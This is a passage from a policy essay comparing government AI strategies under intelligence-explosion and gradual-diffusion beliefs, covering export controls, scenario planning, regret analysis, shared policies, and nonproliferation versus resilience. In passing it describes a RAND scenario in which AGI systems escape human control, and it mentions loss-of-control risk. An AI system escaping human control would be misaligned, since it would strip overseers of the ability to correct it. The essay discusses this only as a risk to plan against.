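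Faster adoption is not desirable for every use. The Pentagon has a reasonable interest in deciding how to conduct military operations, and a supplier's restrictions could hamper it at a critical moment. But Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that existing checks on military, intelligence and police powers are weak, and that AI could weaken them further. Companies are poorly placed to police what governments do with their models, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep the data. If AI replaces officials and soldiers, fewer people will be left to refuse unlawful orders. Better purchasing rules therefore cannot settle a dispute over surveillance or autonomous weapons, because the dispute is about what a government should be able to do.

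### Adoption before an explosion

People who expect an intelligence explosion may have the most urgent reason to want governments to adopt AI faster. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that a government that falls too far behind could not respond to the dangers of advanced AI. Officials would have to understand fast-moving events and supervise companies whose tools were far better than their own. A fixed delay also becomes more harmful as progress accelerates. If AI improved ten times as fast as it does today, an agency that took two years to award a contract would fall behind by what now amounts to 20 years of progress.

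The military is ahead of most civilian agencies in adopting AI. The Defense Department accounts for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, while many of the offices that would oversee AI are civilian. Vaintrob imagines the Bureau of Industry and Security using AI to monitor compliance with export controls, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology using it to test new models quickly. Adopting AI in these ways would help protect a lead. The Bureau has only a few export-control officers abroad, so software that can search shipping records would clearly be useful, if the officers can trust the results.

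A government that puts off adoption also risks rushing it later. After a crisis, it might install powerful AI throughout its agencies with little time for testing and few experts to supervise it. By then, fewer companies might control the most advanced AI, which would weaken the government's bargaining position. Gradual adoption would let agencies make their early mistakes with weaker systems.

Vaintrob accepts that early adoption has its own risks. People who control government AI systems could use them to seize power, other countries could see American adoption as a threat, and extra demand could speed up AI development. In the online discussion of *The AI Adoption Gap*, one reader wanted to see more about the disadvantages, such as government dependence on AI. That dependence matters most on the explosion view, because an agency that relies on an AI company's systems may struggle to restrain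 that company.

Vaintrob prefers measures that would make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff, modernising data systems, letting one agency reuse another's security approval and clearly separating low-risk uses from high-risk ones. Since these reforms may come too late, Vaintrob also wants teams of outside AI experts ready to join the government in an emergency, and a short list of safeguards simple enough to keep in place even when deployment is rushed.

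## How to test a policy against both beliefs

A government that pays to keep outside AI experts ready for an emergency may never need them. Whether the money is well spent depends on how likely the emergency is, how much the experts would help and what else the money could buy. People who argue about AI policy often leave these judgements unstated, so they can disagree for a long time without noticing that they expect different futures.

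"Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, offers a way to make these assumptions explicit. It describes eight possible worlds and considers what American policy should be in each.

### Three questions and eight worlds

The worlds come from three questions with two answers each. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or reach limits and stay uneven, strong in mathematics and coding but weak in judgement? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard for rivals to copy? Is China racing to the frontier, or focusing on using AI while it waits to copy American advances?

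Sullivan and Feldman have in mind a superintelligence that can improve itself, so the question about progress roughly separates the explosion view from the diffusion view. Copying is easy if spies can steal model weights, or if developers can distil a rival's model or train a good one on older chips. It is hard if frontier AI also depends on hardware, data and expertise that nobody can download. The question about China is hard to answer from outside the country, partly because Chinese institutions may pursue different aims. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race for years and that this idea may misrepresent what China is trying to do.

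The table gives what Sullivan and Feldman write about export controls in each world. A blank means that they do not mention them.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten as far as the government can enforce them, at every layer of the chip supply chain |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | |
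| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Useless if China has its own alternative to American chips; otherwise a way to buy time |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | |
| 5 | Limited | Hard | Racing | Valuable for slowing China, but must not hinder the spread of American AI abroad |
| 6 | Limited | Hard | Not racing | |
| 7 | Limited | Easy | Racing | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful to the spread of American AI |
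| 8 | Limited | Easy | Not racing | |

All the blanks fall in worlds where China is not racing, but they are not advice to lift the controls. If superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy but China is not racing, Sullivan and Feldman still want the United States to protect its computing power and model weights. They also think China would probably start racing overnight if the United States succeeded.

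The filled cells show that the value of chip controls depends on how hard it is to catch up, as well as on whether superintelligence is achievable. Sullivan and Feldman consider the controls valuable in a world of limited AI where catching up is hard, and possibly useless in a world of superintelligence where catching up is easy. A debate about explosion and diffusion alone leaves out the difficulty of catching up, as does a simple reading of the explosion view, which implies that controls matter most whenever superintelligence is achievable. Brookings's case for looser controls used both variables, because it claimed that AI progress had stalled and that the leading models had become commodities. If progress had stalled but the models remained hard to copy, a racing China would put the United States in a world where Sullivan and Feldman still want controls.

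Some invented probabilities show how much the missing variable can matter. Suppose an official gives superintelligence a 30 percent chance, hard catch-up 50 percent and a Chinese race 80 percent, and treats the three as independent. Sullivan and Feldman support controls most clearly when catching up is hard and China is racing. The official gives that combination a 40 percent chance (12 percent with superintelligence and 28 percent without). If the official doubles the chance of superintelligence to 60 percent, the split becomes 24 and 16 percent, but the total stays at 40. The case for strict controls gets stronger because more is at stake with superintelligence, but the chance that controls are worth having at all hardly changes. Revising the probability of hard catch-up would change that chance directly.

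The three answers are related. Beijing is more likely to race if it thinks superintelligence is close. As for catch-up, Chinese developers have stayed about six months behind with a small fraction of the chips, which suggests that copying has been fairly easy so far. But this is weak evidence of how easily they could follow a laboratory that had automated its research and kept the results secret.

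### A base case, a hedge and signals to watch

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to begin with a base case, the world they consider most likely, and check whether each major policy makes sense in it. Officials should then consider the worlds where the United States is most exposed, even unlikely ones, and look for ways to avoid or soften the worst outcomes. Sullivan and Feldman's main example is a race to a superintelligence that is hard to copy. Finally, officials should hedge by finding out which policies work in several worlds, which ones the government could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case proved wrong.

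It is hard to judge how reversible a policy is, because its effects can outlast it. If the government revokes a licence to sell chips to China, the chips already delivered stay there, and if it lifts a ban, Chinese factories that grew under the ban's protection will keep competing with American ones. An official who expects slow diffusion and one who expects an intelligence explosion could each claim that the other's policy is the irreversible one, and both would be partly right.

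The procedure also depends on noticing when the base case has become less likely. Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track the pace of frontier progress, how quickly rivals reproduce new capabilities, and shifts in Chinese investment. The National Security Council would use the eight worlds to test policies, and the government would keep a plan ready for each. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sullivan cited a six-month lead in October 2026, but a single figure is not enough to show that the base case has become less likely. If the lag stays the same while American research speeds up, Chinese developers must be speeding up too, and catching up is easier than one would infer from the unchanged lag.

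On the explosion view, signals may arrive too late, because research could accelerate unseen inside a company. A government would then need its plan, legal powers and staff in place before the evidence was clear. Sullivan seems to accept part of this. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a 2025 podcast interview, he called powerful AI within a couple of years a "distinct possibility" that governments must plan for, though not a certainty. He wanted officials to prepare rules and tools, then decide when to use them as the technology developed.

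### Choosing without agreeing on the odds

A base case requires officials to agree on which world is most likely, and often they cannot. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), calls this situation deep uncertainty, which arises when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces interact, how probable the outcomes are or how to value them. In AI policy, people disagree about all three. Researchers dispute whether a shortage of compute would stop automated research from accelerating, forecasters give very different odds, and some people fear a Chinese victory most while others fear losing control of the technology.

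Lempert and colleagues advise looking for a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. An optimal strategy does best in the future its designers expect but may fail badly in another. Lempert and Popper trace the method, called robust decision making, to work at RAND in the early 1990s on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies.

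Analysts usually predict the future and then recommend the best response. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how to run the analysis backwards. Analysts start with a proposed plan, use a computer model to test it under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. Decision-makers can then ask what they would have to believe to choose one option over another.

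A water agency in southern California used this method to re-examine its 2005 plan, which had not considered climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases and found that its costs were too high in about 120. Most of these failures required three conditions together: at least 10 percent less rain and snow, less of it soaking into the ground, and unexpectedly large effects of climate change on imported water. Checking every five years whether supply was keeping up with demand, and correcting the plan if it was not, cut the high-cost cases to about 30. The agency also decided to do more recycling and storage early on, which cut them to 25. People who doubted climate change could support the new plan because it required expensive steps only if the shortages appeared.

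Another RAND analysis shows how a single hidden assumption can decide an argument. In 2007, Congress debated whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the result depended most on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. Almost any other assumption about what Congress would pay reversed the agencies' conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee.

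Nobody has a model of AI and national power as good as a model of a water system. The method is still useful for AI policy, because even a small table of guesses can show which assumption determines the result.

### Regret in a small example

*Regret* is the difference between a policy's payoff in a given world and the payoff of the best policy for that world. In the following example, a government chooses among lead protection, adoption and a mix of the two, without knowing whether it is in an explosion world or a diffusion world. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

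| Policy | Payoff in explosion world | Payoff in diffusion world | Regret in explosion world | Regret in diffusion world | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead protection alone | 60 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Adoption alone | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Mix | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The mix is within 10 points of the best policy in each world, though it is the best in neither. A government that wants to keep its greatest regret small should choose the mix, and it doesn't need to estimate probabilities to do so.

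A government willing to estimate probabilities can compare expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. Let p be the probability of the explosion world. The expected value is 20 + 40p for lead protection alone, 60 − 60p for adoption alone and 50 for the mix. The mix is better than adoption alone if p is above 1/6, and better than lead protection alone if p is below 3/4. A person who puts the chance of an explosion at 20 percent and one who puts it at 70 percent should therefore both choose the mix.

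### When half-measures fail

That agreement depends on the 50 points that the table gives the mix in the explosion world. This figure is based on the assumption that a government can divide its money and attention between two aims and still get most of what full lead protection would have given it. But half-measures may lose the lead. If so, the mix might yield only 20 points in the explosion world while still yielding 50 in the diffusion world.

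The mix's greatest regret is then 40, the same as for lead protection alone. Its expected value becomes 50 − 30p, which is the highest of the three only when p is between 1/3 and 3/7 (about 0.43). Even at p = 0.4, the mix yields 38 points and each of the others 36. The next table repeats the calculation for several payoffs, with the rest of the example unchanged.

| Payoff of the mix in explosion world | Greatest regret of the mix | Probability of explosion at which the mix has the highest expected value |
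|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.17 to 0.75 |
| 35 | 25 | 0.22 to 0.55 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.33 to 0.43 |
| 15 | 45 | None (all three tie at 0.40) |

The forecasts of rapid AI progress discussed earlier ran from 8 to 60 percent, though for different events. If the mix yields 20 in the explosion world, someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 8 or 20 percent should choose adoption alone, and someone who puts it at 60 percent should choose lead protection alone. The mix would then be the best choice for almost nobody, so supporters of doing both need to show that half-measures work.

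Whether half measures work depends on the measure. Training half of a country's officials probably gives about half of the benefit, or more if the government starts with those who need it most. Leaky chip controls also do some good, but a laboratory that spends half of what it would take to stop a foreign intelligence service may gain little protection against that service. Which measures a government chooses can therefore matter more than how it divides the budget. If a few lead-protection measures are useless unless complete, the government may do better to complete those and leave others out than to partly complete them all.

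A government can also change course later. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) recommend policies with built-in ways to do this, such as a safety valve that keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive. For AI, a government could begin with adoption, pay a little to prepare stronger lead-protection measures, and bring them in if it saw research accelerating. Suppose the preparations lower this plan's score in the diffusion world by 5 points, to 55. In the explosion world, it scores 50 if the warning comes in time and zero if it comes too late. If the chance of an explosion is 20 percent, the plan is better than adoption alone only if the warning would come in time in more than 40 percent of explosions. Better reporting from laboratories would make a timely warning more likely, so information about AI research can be worth paying for even if most of it is reassuring.

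Because anyone can invent payoffs that favour a preferred policy, the table varies them to show which changes affect the choice. Someone who rejects the number 50 can substitute another and see the consequences. But regret also depends on which policies are compared, and varying the payoffs does not fix that. In the version where half-measures fail, lead protection and the mix tie with a greatest regret of 40. If a fourth policy is added that yields 0 in the explosion world and 90 in the diffusion world, the greatest regret of lead protection rises to 70, because it falls far short of the new policy in the diffusion world, while that of the mix stays at 40. The mix now looks clearly better although neither policy's payoffs have changed, so an official who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing which policies to compare.

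The example also treats the explosion as a single world, but catching up could be hard or easy in that world. Suppose lead protection yields 60 points there if catching up is hard and nothing if it is easy, and the two are equally likely. Its average in the explosion world then falls to 30. In a choice between lead protection alone and adoption alone, lead protection is now better only if the chance of an explosion is above 57 percent, rather than 40 percent. Doubts about catch-up can therefore change which policy someone prefers, even if their belief about an explosion stays the same.

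### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) also describe eight futures in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, but sort them by how centralised AGI development is and who gains power from it. Their RAND report draws on 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers.

| Development of AGI | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI halted |
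|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leading developer | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In The Wild Frontier, AGI is so cheap and easy to copy that companies, criminals and small states all have it, and governments struggle to respond. In The AGI Coup, AGI systems escape human control. In The New '90s, the United States is more than a year ahead of everyone else and can decide who gets access, which resembles the outcome many supporters of lead protection hope for.

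Centralisation overlaps with catch-up difficulty. If training AGI takes enormous amounts of compute, few can build it, whereas a technical breakthrough that makes it cheap would let many do so. But catching up can be hard even without centralisation, since several laboratories could reach AGI together and still be hard for anyone else to catch.

Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world, and they chose futures for their impact rather than their probability. That is reasonable for a study of extreme outcomes, but it leaves out any world in which AI progress levels off, so testing a policy against the diffusion view requires other scenarios. Sullivan and Feldman's set includes four worlds in which progress levels off. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of five scenarios from a European think tank, includes one, in which AI settles into useful but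 narrow applications. Its scenarios vary in the speed of progress and the concentration of development, so analysts can also compare how a policy performs at different speeds.

To test a policy, analysts have to separate what a government can do, what it cannot control and how well things turn out. Sullivan and Feldman's questions are mostly about conditions that Washington faces, but Pavel and colleagues build the result into each scenario, so an official who starts from The New '90s already knows that the United States has gained. Their set is more useful for working backwards from a result to the assumptions behind it, which they list for every scenario.

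Export controls, for example, may contribute to very different results. In The New '90s, they may be one reason China cannot gather enough compute to compete. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, the denial of advanced chips adds to China's fear of falling permanently behind, and it takes radical action, perhaps by threatening to seize Taiwan. The controls work as designed in both scenarios, but China responds differently, and the payoff tables don't account for its response.

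### Policies that change the odds

The calculations above treat the probability of each world as fixed, whatever the government does. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that this is not quite true. American policy can make catching up harder or easier, and Beijing will decide whether to race based partly on how fast it thinks AI is progressing and how hard it thinks it would be to follow.

The effect can reverse a ranking. In the example, at p = 0.5, lead protection alone has an expected value of 40 and adoption alone has 30. Suppose choosing adoption lowers the probability of an explosion to 0.3, perhaps because companies use more of their chips to serve customers and fewer for research. Adoption alone then has an expected value of 42, while lead protection, under which p stays at 0.5, still has 40. Wider adoption could instead raise p if the revenue from it paid for more research.

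Rivals make this worse, because each responds to what it expects the other to do. A study publicised by RAND found that the race to AGI could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China both accelerate for fear of giving the other a decisive edge, even if both would be safer going slower. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see a serious danger in the expectation that the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because that expectation drives an all-out race. They favour making the AI ecosystem more resilient instead, so that the United States has less to fear from coming second. Officials who prepare only for an intelligence explosion may therefore help cause a race they had listed only as a possibility.

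### Catastrophes and the meaning of success

An average can also hide a small chance of disaster. The 60 points for lead protection in the explosion world might be a certain 60, or a 90 percent chance of 100 and a 10 percent chance of −300, from a war for instance. Few governments would be indifferent between the two. Regret calculated from averages hides this risk as well. If the explosion world is split into a good case and a war, and only lead protection can cause the war, lead protection's greatest regret rises from 40 to 350. The mix yields 50 in both cases, so its greatest regret rises only from 10 to 50.

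One response is to rule out any policy with an intolerable worst case before comparing the rest. But neglecting the frontier could also have an intolerable worst case, such as a hostile state with a monopoly on superintelligence, in which case the rule would leave no policies to compare. Very large negative numbers cause a related problem. If adoption alone scores −600 rather than 0 in the explosion world, the mix beats it whenever the chance of an explosion exceeds 1.5 percent. The choice then depends mostly on whether −600 is a fair score, and evidence about AI progress hardly matters.

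Rivals may also be willing to act differently if a catastrophe would harm them both. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the competition using game theory and finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse, loss of control or proliferation to the model could create conditions for cooperation. The three policies in the example leave out cooperation, which makes a contest look unavoidable.

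Finally, a policy's payoff depends on what counts as success. For Sullivan and Feldman, success means using AI to strengthen national security, broad prosperity and democratic values in the United States and among its allies, which includes keeping American advantages over China. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* disputes the idea of a contest with one finish line and one winner. If both countries can gain from AI in medicine or lose from an accident, scoring only relative advantage leaves out much of what matters. An Indian official might give protecting the American lead a low score in every scenario, because it could keep India dependent, and give the spread of good, cheap models from any source a high one.

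Robust decision making can handle such disagreements better than a single table of payoffs. In a 2003 study, Lempert and colleagues scored strategies for sustainable development by four measures of success, including one for the North and one called "World Green". They found that no fixed strategy was robust. Analysts could test AI policies the same way, by scoring each policy separately for American advantage, worldwide prosperity and the risk of catastrophe, and seeing where the rankings differ.

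## Which policies hold up and which depend on the belief

In July 2025, Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a CSET workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted an essay on what the two camps had in common, and the other authors from both camps revised it until it represented their views. They published it in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The essay is the best direct evidence of which policies people with either belief can support.

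### What the two camps agreed on

Both camps want governments to make frontier developers disclose their safety measures, and want independent auditors to evaluate systems during training as well as at the end. They favour stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for independent safety researchers. They think governments need staff who can track AI progress and test models, especially where national security is at stake. They also want governments to watch for rapid progress that a company keeps secret. Both think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but neither recommends forcing it into everything as fast as possible.

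The Asterisk essay does not discuss chip controls, licences for developers or the publication of model weights, the measures that most divide the two camps. It also leaves out weight security, energy and immigration.

The agreement is also limited because it was reached by six people who had all chosen to look for common ground. They shared a forecast that the world in early 2029 would look much as it did in 2025, which METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic has made less certain. But the policies do not depend on that forecast, and if it were wrong, governments would have more reason to watch for secret progress.

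The camps sometimes support the same policy for different reasons. All six authors agree that nobody has solved *alignment*, the problem of training AI systems to act in line with human values, and that research on it deserves funding. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other safeguards to help control AI as well, while the *AI 2027* team expects those safeguards to fail as AI becomes superhuman. The two camps would therefore probably disagree about whether the research results are good enough to proceed.

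A policy holds up if it does some good whichever belief is right, does little harm if the belief behind it is wrong, and leaves the government free to change course. CFG's *AI Preparedness* applies a similar test, rating more than 40 proposals against the think tank's five scenarios and keeping 20. The ratings are the evaluators' own judgements, and a policy can do well in every scenario and still not be achievable. CFG's first recommendation, a unified European capital market, scores low for political tractability and high for difficulty.

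### Knowing what happens inside laboratories

Reporting is useful under both beliefs, but the two sides want different information. Chan and colleagues want figures on automated research that could reveal the start of an intelligence explosion. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned about what happens after release. They complain that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals and other attackers use AI, and that a leading database of AI incidents relies on news reports. A good reporting law should cover both research and products, so that officials learn about a faulty hospital system as well as a model that a company never released.

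If no intelligence explosion comes, a law requiring companies to report AI failures will have taken up some staff time, but the public will still know more about those failures. A reporting duty is reversible because a legislature can repeal it, unlike the leak of a company's secret to a rival.

The two camps stop agreeing about disclosure when it would give away the lead. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's sequel to *AI 2027*, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, whose team published it, said in a July 2026 podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that under this "Plan A", laboratories should publish basically everything about how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. Other companies and countries could then catch up, which he wants. Without a US-China agreement, the same disclosure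 would help every rival, so people who want to protect a lead have to oppose it.

Audits can also become stricter than both sides would accept. An auditor who evaluates a system during training needs access to it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require an outside evaluation before a company uses a new system internally. If the company also had to wait for the evaluator's approval, the audit would become a licence.

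A ministry can make little use of reports and audits if nobody there understands them, so CFG recommends hiring AI experts at close to industry pay. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) base a whole strategy on government capacity. They want governments to avoid overregulation for now, while building the institutions, information channels and legal authority to regulate well later. The costs would fall mainly on taxpayers. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, and argue that almost anything a government can do to improve the odds of a good outcome even slightly is therefore worth its cost.

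That argument is too broad, because it could justify nearly any expense on a small chance of an enormous effect. A stronger argument for government expertise is that many of the people who could recognise an intelligence explosion could also test the software that a benefits office wants to buy and help write better rules. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay against labelling all of insurance "high-risk", because the label would cover software that merely reads scanned forms. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake, so he has even more reason to want competent officials.

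The two sides are less likely to agree on what these experts should be allowed to order. Winter and Bullock want terms defined in regulations rather than statutes so that officials can update the definitions faster. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust measures that rely on a president acting alone, so they would probably want Congress to limit how far such powers could grow.

### Protecting models, networks and people

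Security for model weights is worth having under both beliefs, up to the level needed to protect against criminals and disloyal staff. That is roughly level 3 on RAND's scale.

Protection against theft by the most capable states is harder to justify on the diffusion view. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that such protection may be impossible without government help. Officials might have to get involved in a company's hiring, buildings and networks, and researchers would work more slowly on isolated machines. If no explosion came, much of that effort would be wasted. But a company can relax its security later and cannot undo a theft, so starting early is safer on the explosion view. Winter and Bullock recommend comprehensive voluntary standards, which would let companies and officials prepare before anyone has to decide how much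 security to require.

Better defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks hold up more easily under both scenarios. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses that cannot defend themselves. They also want to pay security experts who find and report flaws, including in products from outside the technology industry. Against biological attacks, they recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI so that governments can find the gaps.

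Hospitals need secure networks even if their attackers never use AI, and many medical defences against an engineered virus would also help against a natural one. The government can later reduce spending on these defences without having restricted anyone. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive competitive ones, because countries will have to live with AI accidents. If he is right, these defences also add to national power. The two sides disagree only when someone offers these defences as a substitute for restricting access to dangerous models.

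### Electricity, skilled people and public offices

A stronger grid is useful under both beliefs, since it would still supply homes and factories if AI disappoints. Data centres for ever larger training runs are more contentious, even among people who expect an intelligence explosion. Under Plan A, the world would keep adding compute while holding back AI progress. Kokotajlo says that if the agreement collapsed, countries could resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before. He therefore wants the major powers to be able to destroy the new data centres.

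Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought suggests restricting new compute but letting algorithms improve, because countries would need time to build more data centres if the agreement failed. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Neither argument is a reason to delay power line repairs.

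Skilled immigration has supporters in both camps. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali, 2025) lists it among the sources of America's past technological advantage, along with research funding, start-ups and broad access to technology. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns on AI safety, wants easier immigration for top AI talent as well as stricter enforcement of export controls. On the explosion view, a few exceptional researchers matter most, while Ding's theory gives more weight to a large number of competent engineers, but a country can admit both groups.

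People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect diffusion will probably disagree about foreign researchers at frontier laboratories, especially those from China. A company worried about theft may want to exclude people whom a university would gladly train. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of drastic intervention whether they would restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries. Even if a government later lifted such a restriction, researchers who had settled elsewhere might not come back.

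Governments can adopt AI too quickly or too slowly. New York City released a chatbot, evidently without enough testing, that told businesses to break the law. But people already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare because governments offer few of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if governments move too slowly, private companies may take over basic public functions with less accountability. On the explosion view, officials also need good AI tools to keep up with the companies they supervise.

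Both camps oppose giving today's AI autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making, but they may disagree later. The *AI 2027* team thinks it could make sense to hand over important decisions once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are safe, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. For now, careful adoption is a good policy under both beliefs as long as an agency keeps enough skilled staff to check the system's work and to do without it. An agency that dismisses those staff will find adoption hard to reverse.

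### Nonproliferation or resilience

Most of these measures leave companies free to build and sell what they like. The sharpest disagreement is over whether governments should keep dangerous capabilities in few hands or prepare society for their spread.

The journalist Thompson (2026) argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the most urgent disputes about AI policy are really about whether AI is a normal technology. He found Narayanan and Kapoor persuasive on jobs and economic growth but not on danger, and thought the risks could justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their May 2026 essay in reply to him.

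Narayanan and Kapoor point out that their argument for slow economic change does not cover misuse. An attacker can do harm without reorganising a company, so the danger depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. A person can therefore accept the diffusion view and still expect AI-assisted attacks soon.

Narayanan and Kapoor list three features of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of harm that has not yet occurred, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. Chip export controls have at least the first two, yet they call these controls modest because countries routinely restrict sensitive exports, so precedent evidently matters to them as well.

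Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation mainly because they think it would not work for long. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI. The basic techniques are widely known, and models with published weights are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep capabilities scarce, governments would have to restrict open weights, then customers' access to closed models, and perhaps what researchers may publish. A cheaper training method could still make these restrictions ineffective, and a country that had neglected its defences would then suffer more.

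The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, thinks chips do provide a bottleneck. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he notes that a leading AI chip costs about $40,000, so rules for such chips would not affect phones and laptops. Joining many weaker chips together works badly, and the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. These figures suggest that governments could control who trains the next frontier model, but they would have little control over a model that someone has already published, because running a model takes far less compute than training it.

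The history of encryption gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But encryption mainly protects its users, so the case is less relevant to a model that could help someone design a virus.

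Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from cybersecurity is closer to the present problem. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because defenders had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the internet's painful early years, and they do not expect a smooth transition with AI either.

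Chan and colleagues agree that defences may keep up with attacks in cybersecurity, where both can improve at the speed of AI. They are more worried about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can already make these harder to obtain. This is a good answer if the attackers are amateurs, but a weaker one if they are a state or a well-funded group that already has a laboratory.

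A delay helps only if people use it to prepare. Suppose restrictions hold back a dangerous capability by four months. Hospitals that can repair the relevant software flaw in three months will be ready in time. If a vaccine takes a year to develop and distribute, people will still be unprotected for eight months instead of twelve. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help for a short time, and that voluntary tests before release could give defenders a head start. Temporary restrictions and stronger defences can therefore work together.

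The weakness of resilience is that governments have to pass laws, find money, coordinate agencies and warn hospitals and utilities quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is bad at this, which makes it tempting for a president to act alone against a few companies. The lack of a new enforcement system for screening synthetic DNA orders supports their assessment. If a government cannot build defences in time, restrictions may be the only protection it can provide.

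The strictest form of nonproliferation would also bind the leader. *Radical Optionality* leaves such decisions for later, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to forbid superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The paper concedes that the treaty would give up America's lead, risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argues that a race would be worse. On the diffusion view, the treaty would require very large sacrifices to prevent a danger that is not close.

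### Licences and open weights

For people who expect an intelligence explosion, licensing is attractive mainly because a government could stop a company from training or using a dangerous model before its release. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls a joint regulatory regime the linchpin of the plan. The United States and China would each regulate their own companies and check what the other was doing.

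Narayanan and Kapoor object that criminals can ignore licensing rules, and that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Supporters can reply that a developer that needs a huge data centre cannot easily escape notice, even if a criminal who uses a model might. That reply gets weaker as training becomes cheaper, because officials would have to apply the rules to ever smaller developers or leave dangerous models unregulated.

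If the explosion view is wrong, licensing will have slowed useful products and protected established firms, which may then resist repeal. If it is right, the government could have no legal way to intervene without licensing. One compromise would be for companies to notify the government of very large training runs, and for Congress to decide in advance when officials may stop one and when that power expires. This would address the objection to emergency powers, but the law would still restrict companies because of harm that had not yet happened.

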